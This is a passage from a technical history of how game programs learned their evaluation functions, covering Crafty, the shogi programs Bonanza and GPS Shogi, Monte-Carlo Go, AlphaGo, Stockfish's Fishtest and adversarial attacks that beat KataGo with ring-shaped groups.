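where s is the expected score and d is the share of draws. For round 300 of the first experiment, s is 0.567 and d is 0.433, which gives 0.137. Dividing by 60 games and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.048, or about 5 percentage points.

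The drop from 56.7% to 49.2% is 7.5 points, but the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. In the 400-game matches, the score fell by only 1.5 points between rounds 300 and 600, with a standard error of nearly 3. It was lower at round 500, at 44.6%, but recovered by round 600. The average score fell from 50.6% for rounds 300 and 400 to 47.1% for rounds 500 and 600. That 3.5-point drop has a standard error of 2, so the first experiment offers only weak evidence of a decline.

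The decline in the second experiment is much harder to attribute to chance. In rounds 125 and 150 together, the tuned program won 17 games, drew 58 and lost 45, a score of 38.3%, which is nearly four standard errors below 50%.

### Two weights that drifted together

Most of the weights in the second experiment stayed near their defaults, but two that control king safety changed substantially. The weight that scales all the king-safety scores rose from 100 to 362. The other, called asymmetry, which makes Crafty treat the two kings differently, fell from −40 to −132.

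According to Crafty's manual, an asymmetry of −25 cuts the opponent's king-safety scores by 25%. The default of −40 therefore leaves them at 60% of their normal size, and −100 would remove them. By the same arithmetic, the tuned value of −132 would reverse them, so that an exposed enemy king counted slightly in the enemy's favour. The tuned program gave great weight to its own king's safety but no reward for exposing the enemy king.

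Hyatt had described the effect of a milder version of this in *Asymetric king safety* (King, 1999), a newsgroup discussion. Suppose an opponent captures a knight in front of Crafty's castled king. Recapturing with a pawn breaks up the king's shelter, but it may also open a file for an attack on the opponent's king. A program that gives extra weight to its own king's safety, which Hyatt called "passive", will avoid the pawn capture even when the attack is worth more.

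The researchers tested whether these two king-safety weights had caused the harm. When they tuned only these two, both drifted much as before. When they held the two fixed and tuned the other nine, they found no significant difference in strength between the tuned program and the original. So the harm seems to have come mainly from the king-safety weights, although the researchers didn't report the scores from this test.

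### A habit of the annotators

The 2003 paper did not establish what caused the drift. In 2005, Gomboc and colleagues traced it to the mix of positions in the sample. Some verdicts were much more common than others, and tau weights every pair equally. The program could therefore raise tau by getting more of the common verdicts right at the expense of the rare ones.

The positions were also unbalanced in whose turn it was, because annotators usually give a verdict in favour of a player just after that player has moved. Among positions marked as decisive for White, Black was to move in 153,182 and White in 1,720. Among those marked as decisive for Black, White was to move in 78,303 and Black in 889. The researchers noted that a learning program might learn from this that being next to move is bad.

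They did not connect this habit to the asymmetry weight, but Crafty's manual suggests how it could have caused the drift. Crafty applies asymmetry from the point of view of the side to move when the search begins. Suppose both kings are equally exposed, with a normal penalty of 20 points each. Under the default weights, the side to move loses 20 points for its own king and gains 12 for the opponent's, a net loss of 8. Under the weights from round 150, it loses 72 points for its own king and, if the manual's arithmetic holds beyond −100, another 23 for the opponent's. The total loss is about 96 points, almost a full pawn, although neither side has the safer king.

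A penalty like that would match the annotators' verdicts well. But in a game, Crafty is always the side to move when it starts searching, so weights that reflected a habit of annotators would make it defend its own king too much in every game.

The researchers also suggested checking for overfitting by measuring tau on a separate set of positions. That probably wouldn't have caught this fault, because other positions from *Chess Informant* would reflect the same habit.

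### A balanced sample

For a third experiment, the researchers drew 2,341 positions for each combination of verdict and side to move. Two combinations had too few, so they took positions with the right verdict but the wrong side to move and had Crafty play the move it rated best. They accepted that some of these moves might be mistakes that made the verdict wrong. They also cut the search from 16,384 positions to 1,024, which let them run 3,200 rounds.

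When the researchers started again from the defaults, the two king-safety weights barely moved this time. The scaling factor went from 100 to 97 and asymmetry from −40 to −42. Tau rose by only 0.005, from 0.452 to 0.457, compared with 0.094 in the second experiment. Much of that earlier gain may therefore have come from the lopsided sample, but the researchers had also changed the search effort, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

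They played 60 games with the weights from every 200th round. They also played the default weights against themselves, and one of the two identical programs scored 53.3%, which shows how much luck affects a 60-game score. The 16 tuned versions scored between 36.7% and 51.7%. Together they won 234 games, drew 448 and lost 278, scoring 47.7%. That is about two standard errors below 50%, or a deficit of about 16 Elo points.

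Gomboc and colleagues concluded that their tuned weights performed as well as hand-tuned ones. The match results support that but don't rule out a small loss in playing strength. The method could replace years of manual adjustment when the starting weights were bad, but it did not improve on weights that were already good.

Some differences between the annotators' aims and the programmer's remained after the sample was balanced. Crafty penalised positions with many blocked pawns, and late in the third experiment the scaling factor for this penalty fell from about 100 to 67. Annotators had no reason to mark such positions down, because a blocked position isn't bad in itself. Hyatt had included the penalty because Crafty played mostly against people on internet chess servers, and people handle blocked positions better than programs do.

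The researchers thought it would be better in the long run to accept some losses in blocked positions and add features that helped Crafty play them well. Until someone added those features, lowering the penalty could make Crafty lose games against people. The test matches could not measure this effect, because both players were versions of Crafty and neither handled blocked positions better than the other.

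## Shogi: putting the search inside the training, 2006 to 2014

In shogi, weights fitted to human judgements were clearly better than good hand-set ones, which had seldom been true in chess. Within a few years, most of the leading shogi programs used fitted weights.

Shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. This gives them more legal moves than chess players have and makes a lead in material less important, especially late in the game. A shogi program therefore depends even more on its evaluation function than a chess program does.

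Kunihito Hoki, a chemist at Tohoku University, began writing the shogi program Bonanza as a hobby in about 2004, and it won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006. It searched much as chess programs did, and most of its knowledge of shogi was in an evaluation function with more than 10,000 weights, too many to set by hand. Hoki fitted them to about 60,000 games and described the method in *局面評価の学習を目指した探索結果の最適制御* (2006), a paper on controlling the results of a search.

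### Searching, comparing and searching again

Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, described a more developed version of the method, Minimax Tree Optimization. Both versions repeat the same steps:

1. In each position from the expert games, make every legal move and follow the captures until the position is quiet.
2. For each move, keep the leaf position at the end of the best line.
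3. Compare the leaf for the expert's move with the leaf for each rejected move, and add a penalty if the rejected move scores higher or nearly as high.
4. Change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total penalty.
5. After several such changes, search again, because the best lines may have changed.

Deep Thought's tuning program had also compared leaf positions, but it fitted their scores to adjusted targets. Hoki and Kaneko instead minimized

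J = Σ T(s(expert's move) − s(rejected move)) + λ₀ × (sum of piece values − 6,500) + λ₁ × Σ |positional weight|

T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(ax))

The first sum covers every rejected move in every position, and s is the score of the leaf that the search reached. The constant a was 0.0273, on a scale where a pawn was worth 122 points in an early experiment. T is 0.06 when the expert's move scores 100 points higher than the rejected move, 0.5 when the two are level, and 0.94 when the expert's move scores 100 points lower.

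T can never exceed 1, so it rises only from 0.94 to 0.9997 if the expert's move trails by 300 points instead of 100. With the same scale, the Bradley-Terry loss would rise from 2.8 to 8.2. This matters because expert games contain both blunders and moves too deep for a shallow search to evaluate correctly. A loss that keeps growing gives these moves the most weight, while T gives them little and depends mainly on close comparisons. Deep Thought's team had tried something similar with the formula that made smaller corrections for larger errors.

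The slopes of J for common and rare features differed by a factor of more than ten million, so changing each weight in proportion to its slope would have left the rare features' weights almost untouched. Hoki and Kaneko instead used only the direction of the slope and moved each weight by one unit at a time. Because these steps were small, most of the best lines stayed the same, and the program could change the weights 32 times before it had to search again.

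### What the two extra terms prevent

Without the second term in the formula, the program can reduce the penalty by multiplying every weight by the same number, which doesn't change a single move. Suppose the expert's move leads by 50 points in 94 of 100 comparisons and trails by 50 in the other six. The total penalty is

94 × 0.203 + 6 × 0.797 = 23.9

Doubling every weight doubles the gaps, and the penalty falls to

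94 × 0.061 + 6 × 0.939 = 11.4

The 94% is realistic because Hoki and Kaneko measured it in an experiment with piece values alone, using Tesauro's comparison training, which has no such term. The piece values kept rising together, although their ratios still needed improvement. If most comparisons had gone the wrong way, the values would have shrunk toward zero.

Minimax Tree Optimization prevents this by holding the sum of the 13 piece values at 6,500. At each step, six of the values rise by one point, six fall by one point, and the other stays the same. The value of a pawn settled within 100 rounds with this constraint, but kept climbing when Hoki and Kaneko removed it.

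The third term penalizes every positional weight that isn't zero. Fixing a single comparison can justify raising a weight by only about a twentieth of a pawn, so a larger weight needs support from more comparisons. Without this penalty, agreement with the training games kept rising, but agreement with games not used in training worsened after about 50 rounds. After 200 rounds, 0.2% of the weights were zero, compared with 96.3% with the penalty.

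### More than forty million weights

The largest evaluation function in the 2014 experiments had four groups of weights.

| What the weights describe | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Value of each type of piece | 13 |
| Positions of a king and one other piece | 60,876 |
| Positions of both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| Positions of a king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

At most 2,800 of these features appear in any one position, so the program could still calculate scores quickly.

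Hoki and Kaneko trained the function on 47,566 games, mostly between professionals. The games provided about 4.5 million expert moves and 368 million comparisons with rejected moves. Two hundred rounds of training took about a week on one workstation. On 1,000 games kept out of training, the program's shallow search chose the expert's move 37% of the time, the highest rate of any version they tested.

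Hoki and Kaneko also compared their method, Minimax Tree Optimization, with comparison training, using only the first two groups of weights. Versions trained by each method played 500-game matches against a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, a strong program with mostly hand-tuned weights. Minimax Tree Optimization raised the score from 11.2% to 59.4%, while comparison training reached at most 19.5%. Hoki and Kaneko had tuned comparison training's step size themselves, taking the best of five trials, so a specialist might have achieved a higher score with it. But both methods learned from the same expert moves, so the large gap shows how much the results depended on the details of the fitting.

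The full function also won 75% to 85% of its games against the version without the last group of weights when both programs searched to the same depth, from two to eight plies. Training used a search of only one ply before following captures, so the gains from shallow training carried over to deeper play.

### Tournaments and direct matches

By the time Bonanza won the championship again in 2013, other developers had adopted Hoki's ideas. GPS Shogi used a handwritten evaluation function until 2008, switched to a variant of Hoki's method in 2009 and won that year's championship. Hoki and Kaneko noted that no program with a conventional handwritten function had reached the top five in the five most recent championships.

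Matches in which only the evaluation function differs are better evidence than championship results. Kaneko and Yamaguchi, in *将棋の棋譜を利用した，大規模な評価関数の調整* (2008), put a learned function with about 22,000 weights into GPS Shogi. This version beat the same program with its original function by 76 games to 32.

This worked much better in shogi than in chess, partly because there was more data to learn from. Deep Thought's team had only 868 games. The hand-tuned functions that learning had to improve on were also weaker in shogi, while those in chess were already good enough to beat grandmasters.

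Hoki and Kaneko also tried their method on the chess program Crafty. They kept its existing evaluation function and added 39,312 weights for the positions of a king and another piece, fitting these weights to 13,440 games between strong players on an internet server. Agreement with expert moves and the number of chess problems solved tended to rise, but only moderately. Without match results, it isn't clear that Crafty played any better.

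### Did lower penalties mean stronger play?

In Hoki and Kaneko's shogi experiments, agreement and playing strength rose together and levelled off at about the same time. Hoki and Kaneko ran the training from 444 random sets of piece values and had the resulting programs play each other. The runs ended in different local minima, and programs from runs with lower penalties tended to play better. The correlation between the penalty and the Elo rating was −0.60. In 78 runs that searched one ply deeper during training, the correlation was −0.86 and the average rating was 58 points higher.

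This is the best evidence so far that fitting expert moves more closely makes a program stronger. However, these programs evaluated positions using only piece values. As with Crafty's recovery from bad starting weights, the result may not apply to a program that already has good piece values and is adjusting millions of finer weights.

The choice of experts also mattered. Hoki and Kaneko trained versions of the full function on five sets of amateur games, each as large as the professional set, and played them against the version trained on professional games.

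| Amateurs' ratings | Score against the professional-trained version |
|---|---|
| 1010–1279 | 33% |
| 1280–1489 | 35% |
| 1490–1769 | 39% |
| 1770–2049 | 43% |
| 2050 and above | 42% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest groups is less than 70 Elo points, far less than the gap between the players themselves. This may be partly because every version started from weights already fitted to professional games. The amateurs had also played faster games, so their moves were probably worse than their ratings suggest.

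### The same moves, different values

Kaneko and Yamaguchi (2010), in *将棋の棋譜を利用した大規模な評価関数の学習*, tested how much the result depended on the penalty formula. They compared Hoki's curve with three common alternatives: the logistic loss used with the Bradley-Terry model, an exponential loss, and a hinge loss, which is zero once the expert's move leads by a set margin.

They also tried search windows of 3, 8 and 16 pawns. To save time, a program can stop searching a rejected move once its score clearly differs from that of the expert's move by more than the window.

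They first searched about 200 games with piece values from Gekisashi, another leading program, then reset the values to zero and tried to recover them from the experts' choices. Gekisashi valued a rook at 9.5 pawns. On the same professional games, the logistic loss with the narrowest window gave 8.0 pawns, while the hinge loss with the widest window gave 3.5. Using amateur games instead made little difference.

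Each run used a single round of searching, so more rounds might have brought the values closer together. Every run put the pieces in a broadly sensible order, but the values for the rook differed by a factor of more than two. Expert moves contain much less information about how much each piece is worth than about how the pieces rank.

Kaneko and Yamaguchi then trained GPS Shogi's full function, with about 4.7 million weights, using the logistic loss. All the weights except the piece values started at zero. In each round, they trained the program on 3,000 professional games and measured its agreement with the moves in other games. The trained version then played 40 games against the old hand-tuned version and 40 against the version that had won the 2009 championship.

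| Round | Move agreement | Wins–losses against hand-tuned version | Wins–losses against 2009 champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 16–24 | 4–36 |
| 2 | 40.4% | 26–14 | 4–36 |
| 3 | 41.9% | 31–9 | 7–33 |
| 4 | 42.6% | 32–8 | 11–29 |
| 5 | 43.0% | 29–11 | 18–22 |
| 6 | 43.5% | 35–5 | 13–27 |

The program overtook the hand-tuned version in its second round, and all six rounds took less than a week. In the last round, agreement rose again, but the score against the 2009 champion fell from 18 wins to 13. A drop of that size in 40 games could easily be luck, and the score against the hand-tuned version rose in the same round. Kaneko and Yamaguchi thought the drop might also reflect how hard it is to improve steadily against several opponents at once.

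Their 2008 experiments give clearer evidence of a limit. They retrained the 22,000-weight function with a cap on the total size of its weights and measured its disagreement with experts on separate games. Disagreement here is roughly the number of rejected moves per position that the function scores above the expert's move. At five stages of training, the capped function played 40 games against the uncapped version.

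| Disagreement | Wins–losses |
|---|---|
| 4.075 | 23–17 |
| 4.022 | 23–17 |
| 4.016 | 24–16 |
| 3.978 | 22–18 |
| 3.946 | 20–20 |

Disagreement with expert moves fell at every stage, but the match results didn't improve. The gains in agreement were small, and 40 games are too few to detect a small gain in strength. Still, the results show that agreement with fresh expert moves can improve steadily without a noticeable improvement in play.

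### Tuning the objective itself

Sato, Miwa and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Objective Function Parameters for Strength in Computer Game-Playing*, wrote that more agreement with expert moves doesn't always make a program stronger, and that the relationship between the two was unclear. They still trained programs on expert games, but they used an evolutionary algorithm to vary the objective function's settings and chose which to keep by the Elo ratings of the programs trained with them. The resulting programs were stronger than ones trained with conventional objectives.

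Sato and Takahashi (2014), in *対局に基づいた教師データの重要度の学習*, applied the same idea to the training data. Ordinary training weights every expert position equally, although in some positions only one move avoids defeat and in others several moves are equally good. Sato and Takahashi thought equal weighting gave too much influence to the arrangement of pieces in the opening. They gave each game a weight that multiplied the penalties from its positions.

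They began with 50 random sets of importances and trained an evaluation function with each. The 50 programs then played one another, most of them in at least 2,000 games. At each step, the algorithm shifted the values it would try next slightly toward the two best sets and away from the worst, trained a new program with them, and replaced the lowest-rated program with the new one. This continued for 400 steps and took about 12 days on 33 computers.

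The final program scored 58.1% over 2,000 games against one that gave the same 10,000 training games equal importance, a gain of about 57 Elo points. When importance varied by stage of the game instead of by individual game, the score was 56.1%. Much of the gain came from selection alone, because the best of the 50 random sets of game importances scored 55.2%.

The importances also showed which expert choices helped the program most. Positions late in the game counted for more, except in the last few moves, when the game was often already decided or depended on a checkmate that the training search was too shallow to find. Games with more elaborate defences around the king also tended to count for more. In the test matches, the new program built one such defence, the silver crown, 175 times, against 61 for the ordinary program. It built the simpler Mino defence 77 times, against 131 for the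 ordinary program.

Professionals play both defences, so matching their moves gives little basis for preferring one. The match results provided a basis for favouring the defence that worked better for the program. This preference might not suit a human player, or even a program with a different search.

### Kings in enemy territory

Most shogi pieces attack mainly forwards, so a king that reaches the opponent's side of the board can be very hard to checkmate. Players call this an entering king. It reverses some of the usual rules about king safety, and a program trained on few such positions may evaluate them badly.

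Hoki anticipated the problem when choosing Bonanza's training games in 2006. Half of the 60,000 games came from professional events. Hoki selected the other half from 500,000 games from an online shogi club, taking only those in which a king had advanced at least as far as the row in front of the opponent's camp. Hoki didn't test how Bonanza would have played without the online games.

The extra games did not cover every case. Hoki published the scores Bonanza gave to an enemy rook when Bonanza's own king stood on one particular square of the opponent's back row. Such positions were extremely rare even in the enlarged collection, so these scores had not settled at all. The score was +344 points with the rook on one square and −382 with it on the next. That difference is larger than the 700 points at which Bonanza valued winning a rook in an exchange.

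These were the weights Bonanza had used to win the championship. A serious misjudgement can have little effect on tournament results if the positions it affects almost never occur.

Hoki thought more games might help but doubted that a separate weight for every arrangement could work once features involved three or more pieces. He suggested calculating the scores from a smooth formula instead, so that examples on one square would also inform the scores for nearby squares. The penalty on positional weights in the 2014 method also helps somewhat, because it pushes poorly supported weights toward zero. That would remove wild differences like the one between the two rook squares, but the program still wouldn't learn how to play the position.

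Rare pieces cause a milder version of the same problem. In Hoki and Kaneko's experiments with piece values, changing a pawn's value by 500 points changed the average penalty by 0.04. The same change to a promoted lance, a much rarer piece, changed the penalty by only 0.0004, so expert moves provided very little information about that piece's value.

Another of Bonanza's errors came from common positions. It slightly overvalued an enemy gold general, one of the pieces that usually guard the king, on two squares. In the training games, the enemy king often stood next to a gold on those squares. Bonanza's features recorded the positions of its own king and the enemy gold but not the enemy king, so the gold got credit for the shelter it usually gave. Hoki suggested choosing the games differently or adding a feature for both kings and the gold. The 2014 function had weights for both kings combined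 with each other type of piece.

Bonanza had no learned score for an enemy pawn directly in front of its king on a certain square, because its training search never ended in such a position. This gap in the training data was harmless because the search used in play followed the same rules and never ended in one either. A missing weight matters only if play reaches positions that the training did not include.

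### Positions the experts didn't supply

Developers could also have a program create the positions that expert games lacked. *自己対戦棋譜を利用した半教師あり学習による将棋の評価関数の学習*, a study of learning from self-play, justifies this by noting that the supply of human games is limited and that some positions seldom appear in them, which makes the features of those positions hard to train.

The program first learned from expert games, then played against itself. It added some positions from the self-play games to its training data, using the gap between the scores of its two best moves as a measure of reliability. The best version scored up to 56.8% against a program trained on expert games alone, a gain of about 48 Elo points.

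In 2013, other researchers tested three ways of generating extra positions and moves, and they also obtained a stronger shogi program. In one method, the program took over an expert game after the first 30 moves and played both sides. The expert openings gave the games variety, and 30 moves was early enough for the program to depart from what the experts had played.

These labels come from the program being trained, whereas people can make fresh comparisons for a reward model. If the program misevaluates an entering king, it may choose the wrong move and then learn from that choice. Self-play can correct the error only if the search is deep enough to find a better move than the evaluation function alone would select.

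## Go and chess engines after expert games, 2007 to 2026

Shogi programmers added self-play to their expert games, while the strongest Go programs eventually used no expert games. This removed the experts' habits from the training data but left errors that a program never exploits when it plays against itself. Some of these errors remain in programs far stronger than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Counting stones is a poor way to tell who is ahead. In the mid-2000s nobody had a strong evaluation function for Go, so programmers used random games to evaluate positions instead.

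### Better moves, worse estimates

A Monte-Carlo program evaluates a position by quickly playing it out to the end many times, with some randomness in the moves. If White wins 620 of 1,000 playouts, the program estimates White's chance of winning at 62%. The rule that chooses moves during the playouts is called the playout policy.

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, found that better moves in the playouts don't always give better estimates, though it had seemed natural that they would. Through self-play, they trained a new playout policy that won over 90% of its games against the handcrafted policy of MoGo, then the strongest program on a 9×9 board. Then they ran 1,000 playouts with each policy from each of 200 positions that people had labelled with the correct result. The learned policy's estimates were much less accurate than the handcrafted policy's,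 however much randomness the researchers added to its moves.

The full program also played worse with the learned policy. It won 48.6% of its games against GnuGo, an older Go program, with the handcrafted policy, 9.4% with the learned one and 8.9% with random moves. Gelly and Silver suggested that each policy has its own bias, which can steer the playouts toward an unlikely result even when the individual moves are good.

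### Errors that cancel

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, turned this idea into a training method. Let δ be the change in a position's true value caused by one move, which is zero for a perfect move. They defined two quantities, each averaged over many positions:

error of single moves = E[δ²]

imbalance = (E[δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T])²

E is the average over playouts, and T is the number of moves to the end of the game. A strong policy has a small error on each move, while a balanced policy may make large errors as long as White's and Black's add up to about zero, because only the balance affects the average result of many playouts.

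In their illustration, two players make 50 moves each from a level position. In the strong pair, one player loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other 0.2, for totals of 5 and 10 points, so the estimate is off by 5 however many playouts the program runs. In the weak pair, both players lose an average of 0.5 points per move, or 25 points each, and the losses cancel. A single playout by the weak pair typically ends about 5 points from the true value, but the average of 30 playouts is off by only about 1.

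Silver and Tesauro's program balanced a policy by running a batch of playouts from a position that a deep search had already evaluated. If Black won more often than the search's value implied, the program ran a second batch to measure which weights helped Black win, and adjusted them. It needed separate batches because a few lucky games in a shared batch could distort both measurements in the same way.

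They compared this with two ways of making the moves stronger, using tiny boards and about 100 weights for small patterns of stones. Imitation raised the probability of moves chosen by an expert, in this case Fuego, another Go program. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to win more self-play games. The table gives Elo ratings for each policy playing on its own and for a simple search that used it for playouts.

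| Policy | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Imitation | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, stopped early | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Balancing | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |

Balancing produced the best search on both boards, about 250 points better than imitation. With reinforcement learning, longer training made the policy play much better but evaluate positions less accurately. On the 5×5 board, its estimates became more accurate for the first 20,000 games and then got worse.

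Part of balancing's advantage may come from its data. It learned from the values of positions, while imitation learned only which moves to play.

*Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (Huang, Coulom and Lin) tested the method in Erica, a competitive Go program. On a 9×9 board, Erica won 68.9% of its games against Fuego with weights fitted to strong players' moves, and 77.9% with balanced weights. The 77.9% was among the best results from many runs, but most of the other runs with similar settings also scored above 70%. On a 19×19 board, Erica did worse with the balanced weights, winning 33.2% of its games against GnuGo compared with 42.0% with the fitted weights, though it had learned the balanced weights on the smaller board.

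The two sets of weights were very different. The balanced policy was far more likely to save threatened stones by capturing the attackers. Huang and colleagues suggested that strong players sometimes have a subtler move elsewhere that a playout policy cannot find. The balanced policy also favoured some ugly shapes that strong players almost never choose, perhaps because they help the playouts correctly determine whether a group survives.

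Even with this objective, Erica stopped getting stronger after about 60 rounds, although the error on the training positions kept falling for 100.

### AlphaGo's two uses of human games

In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first win by a program against a professional on the full board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used human games to learn which moves to consider, and why it could not use them in the same way to learn the value of a position.

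DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Small gains in accuracy brought large gains in playing strength, so agreement with human moves was still a useful guide to strength at this stage.

Silver and colleagues then improved a copy of this network through self-play. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the original to suggest moves. They thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while the copy had learned to focus on a single best one. To guide the search, the network only needs to rank the best move near the top, as with move ordering in chess programs.

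The values came from a separate network, which predicted the winner. When the team trained it on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The network had memorized the results of the training games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Texel's tuning data had the same kind of repetition, but Texel had only 400 weights, too few to memorize thousands of games.

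DeepMind's later paper on AlphaGo Zero lists the error of 0.37 beside errors measured on a scale where always predicting a 50% chance of winning gives 0.25. If 0.37 is on the same scale, the network would have done better on new games by always predicting 50%.

To fix this, the team had the stronger policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorizing. The new training positions came from separate games, and the players were no longer human. If the network had been memorizing because positions from the same game shared a result, the separate games probably mattered more than the change of players.

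### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network whose weights were random. It had two outputs: a probability for each move, *p*, and a prediction of the winner, *v*. The program repeated three steps:

1. Play games against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
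2. For each position, record how often the search tried each move (π) and who won the game (*z*).
3. Adjust the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The first part of the formula fits the values to the results of games. The second part is ordinary imitation, with the program's own search as the expert. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by copying it, and the next search starts from a better network.

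For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on human games. They tested both on professional games that neither had trained on.

| Network | Agreement with professionals' moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play networks matched fewer of the professionals' moves than the human-trained ones but were better at predicting who would win the professionals' games. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite of the second result.) The self-play program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

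The team also found that, with the same training data, using one network for both moves and values instead of two separate networks slightly reduced agreement with professionals' moves but made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. The gain came partly from faster computation and partly from more accurate values.

A program trained on human games could still be strong. AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm with human data and handcrafted features, beat top professionals 60–0 online, though it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. Training on human games also need not lead to memorizing. When predicting the winner, the human-trained network in the comparison had an error of 0.177 on its training games and 0.185 on new games from the same server. Training one network to both choose moves and predict winners may have helped, because it had to learn features that were useful for both.

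### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Chess programmers also moved away from human judgement. According to Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in a Lichess user's forum post, *SF wiki exploration*, the engine's handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural network that replaced it. The developers deleted the old function in August 2023. For version 18, released in 2026, they could train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero. Leela learned through self-play, so game results influence Stockfish's values indirectly. Any errors in Leela's evaluations can also pass to Stockfish.

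A new network has to win games before Stockfish's developers adopt it. They run the matches on Fishtest, which spreads the games over volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a developer makes the new network the default in a copy of the program, which then plays the current version, first in fast games and then in slower ones.

After each batch of games, Fishtest decides whether to stop the test by comparing two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2.5 points on Fishtest's rating scale. It calculates how many times as likely the results are under the second hypothesis as under the first, and takes the logarithm of this ratio. The test passes at +2.94 and fails at −2.94, when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Tests of clear improvements and clear failures therefore finish quickly,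 while tests of small effects take longer.

The system also scores games in pairs. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes five possible results for a pair, from two losses to two wins, and reports that scoring pairs requires substantially fewer games than scoring each game separately as a win, draw or loss. If each program plays White once from an opening that favours White, the advantage largely cancels within the pair.

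An example in NextChessMove's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* shows how small the accepted improvements can be.

| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast games | 135,008 | 36,614 | 36,152 | 62,242 | 1.2 Elo |
| Slower games | 28,864 | 8,007 | 7,749 | 13,108 | 3.1 Elo |

Crafty's 60-game matches could not have detected a difference 20 times as large. A useless change has about a 5% chance of passing each of the two Fishtest tests, so at most about one in 400 useless changes should pass both. Repeated attempts raise that chance, and this network passed only after its developer slightly adjusted its scaling.

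Matches also settle questions that accuracy alone can't, such as whether a better evaluation is worth a loss of speed. In August 2026 the developers adopted a network that evaluated positions better than the old one but was slightly slower. The better evaluation outweighed the lost speed in very long games, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* says this kind of testing is generally regarded as the most important process in modern engine development, and lists its advantages over test positions.

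However, a match tests a program only on the positions it reaches against that opponent. Two versions of the same engine are likely to misjudge the same positions, so neither will exploit the other's errors. Correcting an error that loses half a point in one game out of 10,000 would gain about 0.03 Elo, far too little for Fishtest to detect.

### KataGo and the ring-shaped groups

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had an error of this kind. It learned through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. People had played against it and analysed their games with it for years without discovering the error.

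Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. It played a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games early by passing. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary found a more serious fault.

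The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs could beat the adversary.

Searching further helped KataGo only a little against the adversary. The amount of search is measured in visits, which are roughly the number of times the search runs the network before a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

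A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records. Playing without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people used the same trick successfully against several other strong programs.

### Defences that worked until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 network that had this training, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing ring-shaped groups.

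*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small overlapping areas of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it judge large groups by a local rule that fails for rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

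| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries captured rings. The win rates are not a fair ranking of the defences, because the researchers used different amounts of computing for the attacks. But the transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks were the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same misjudgement is unlikely to explore positions that would expose it.

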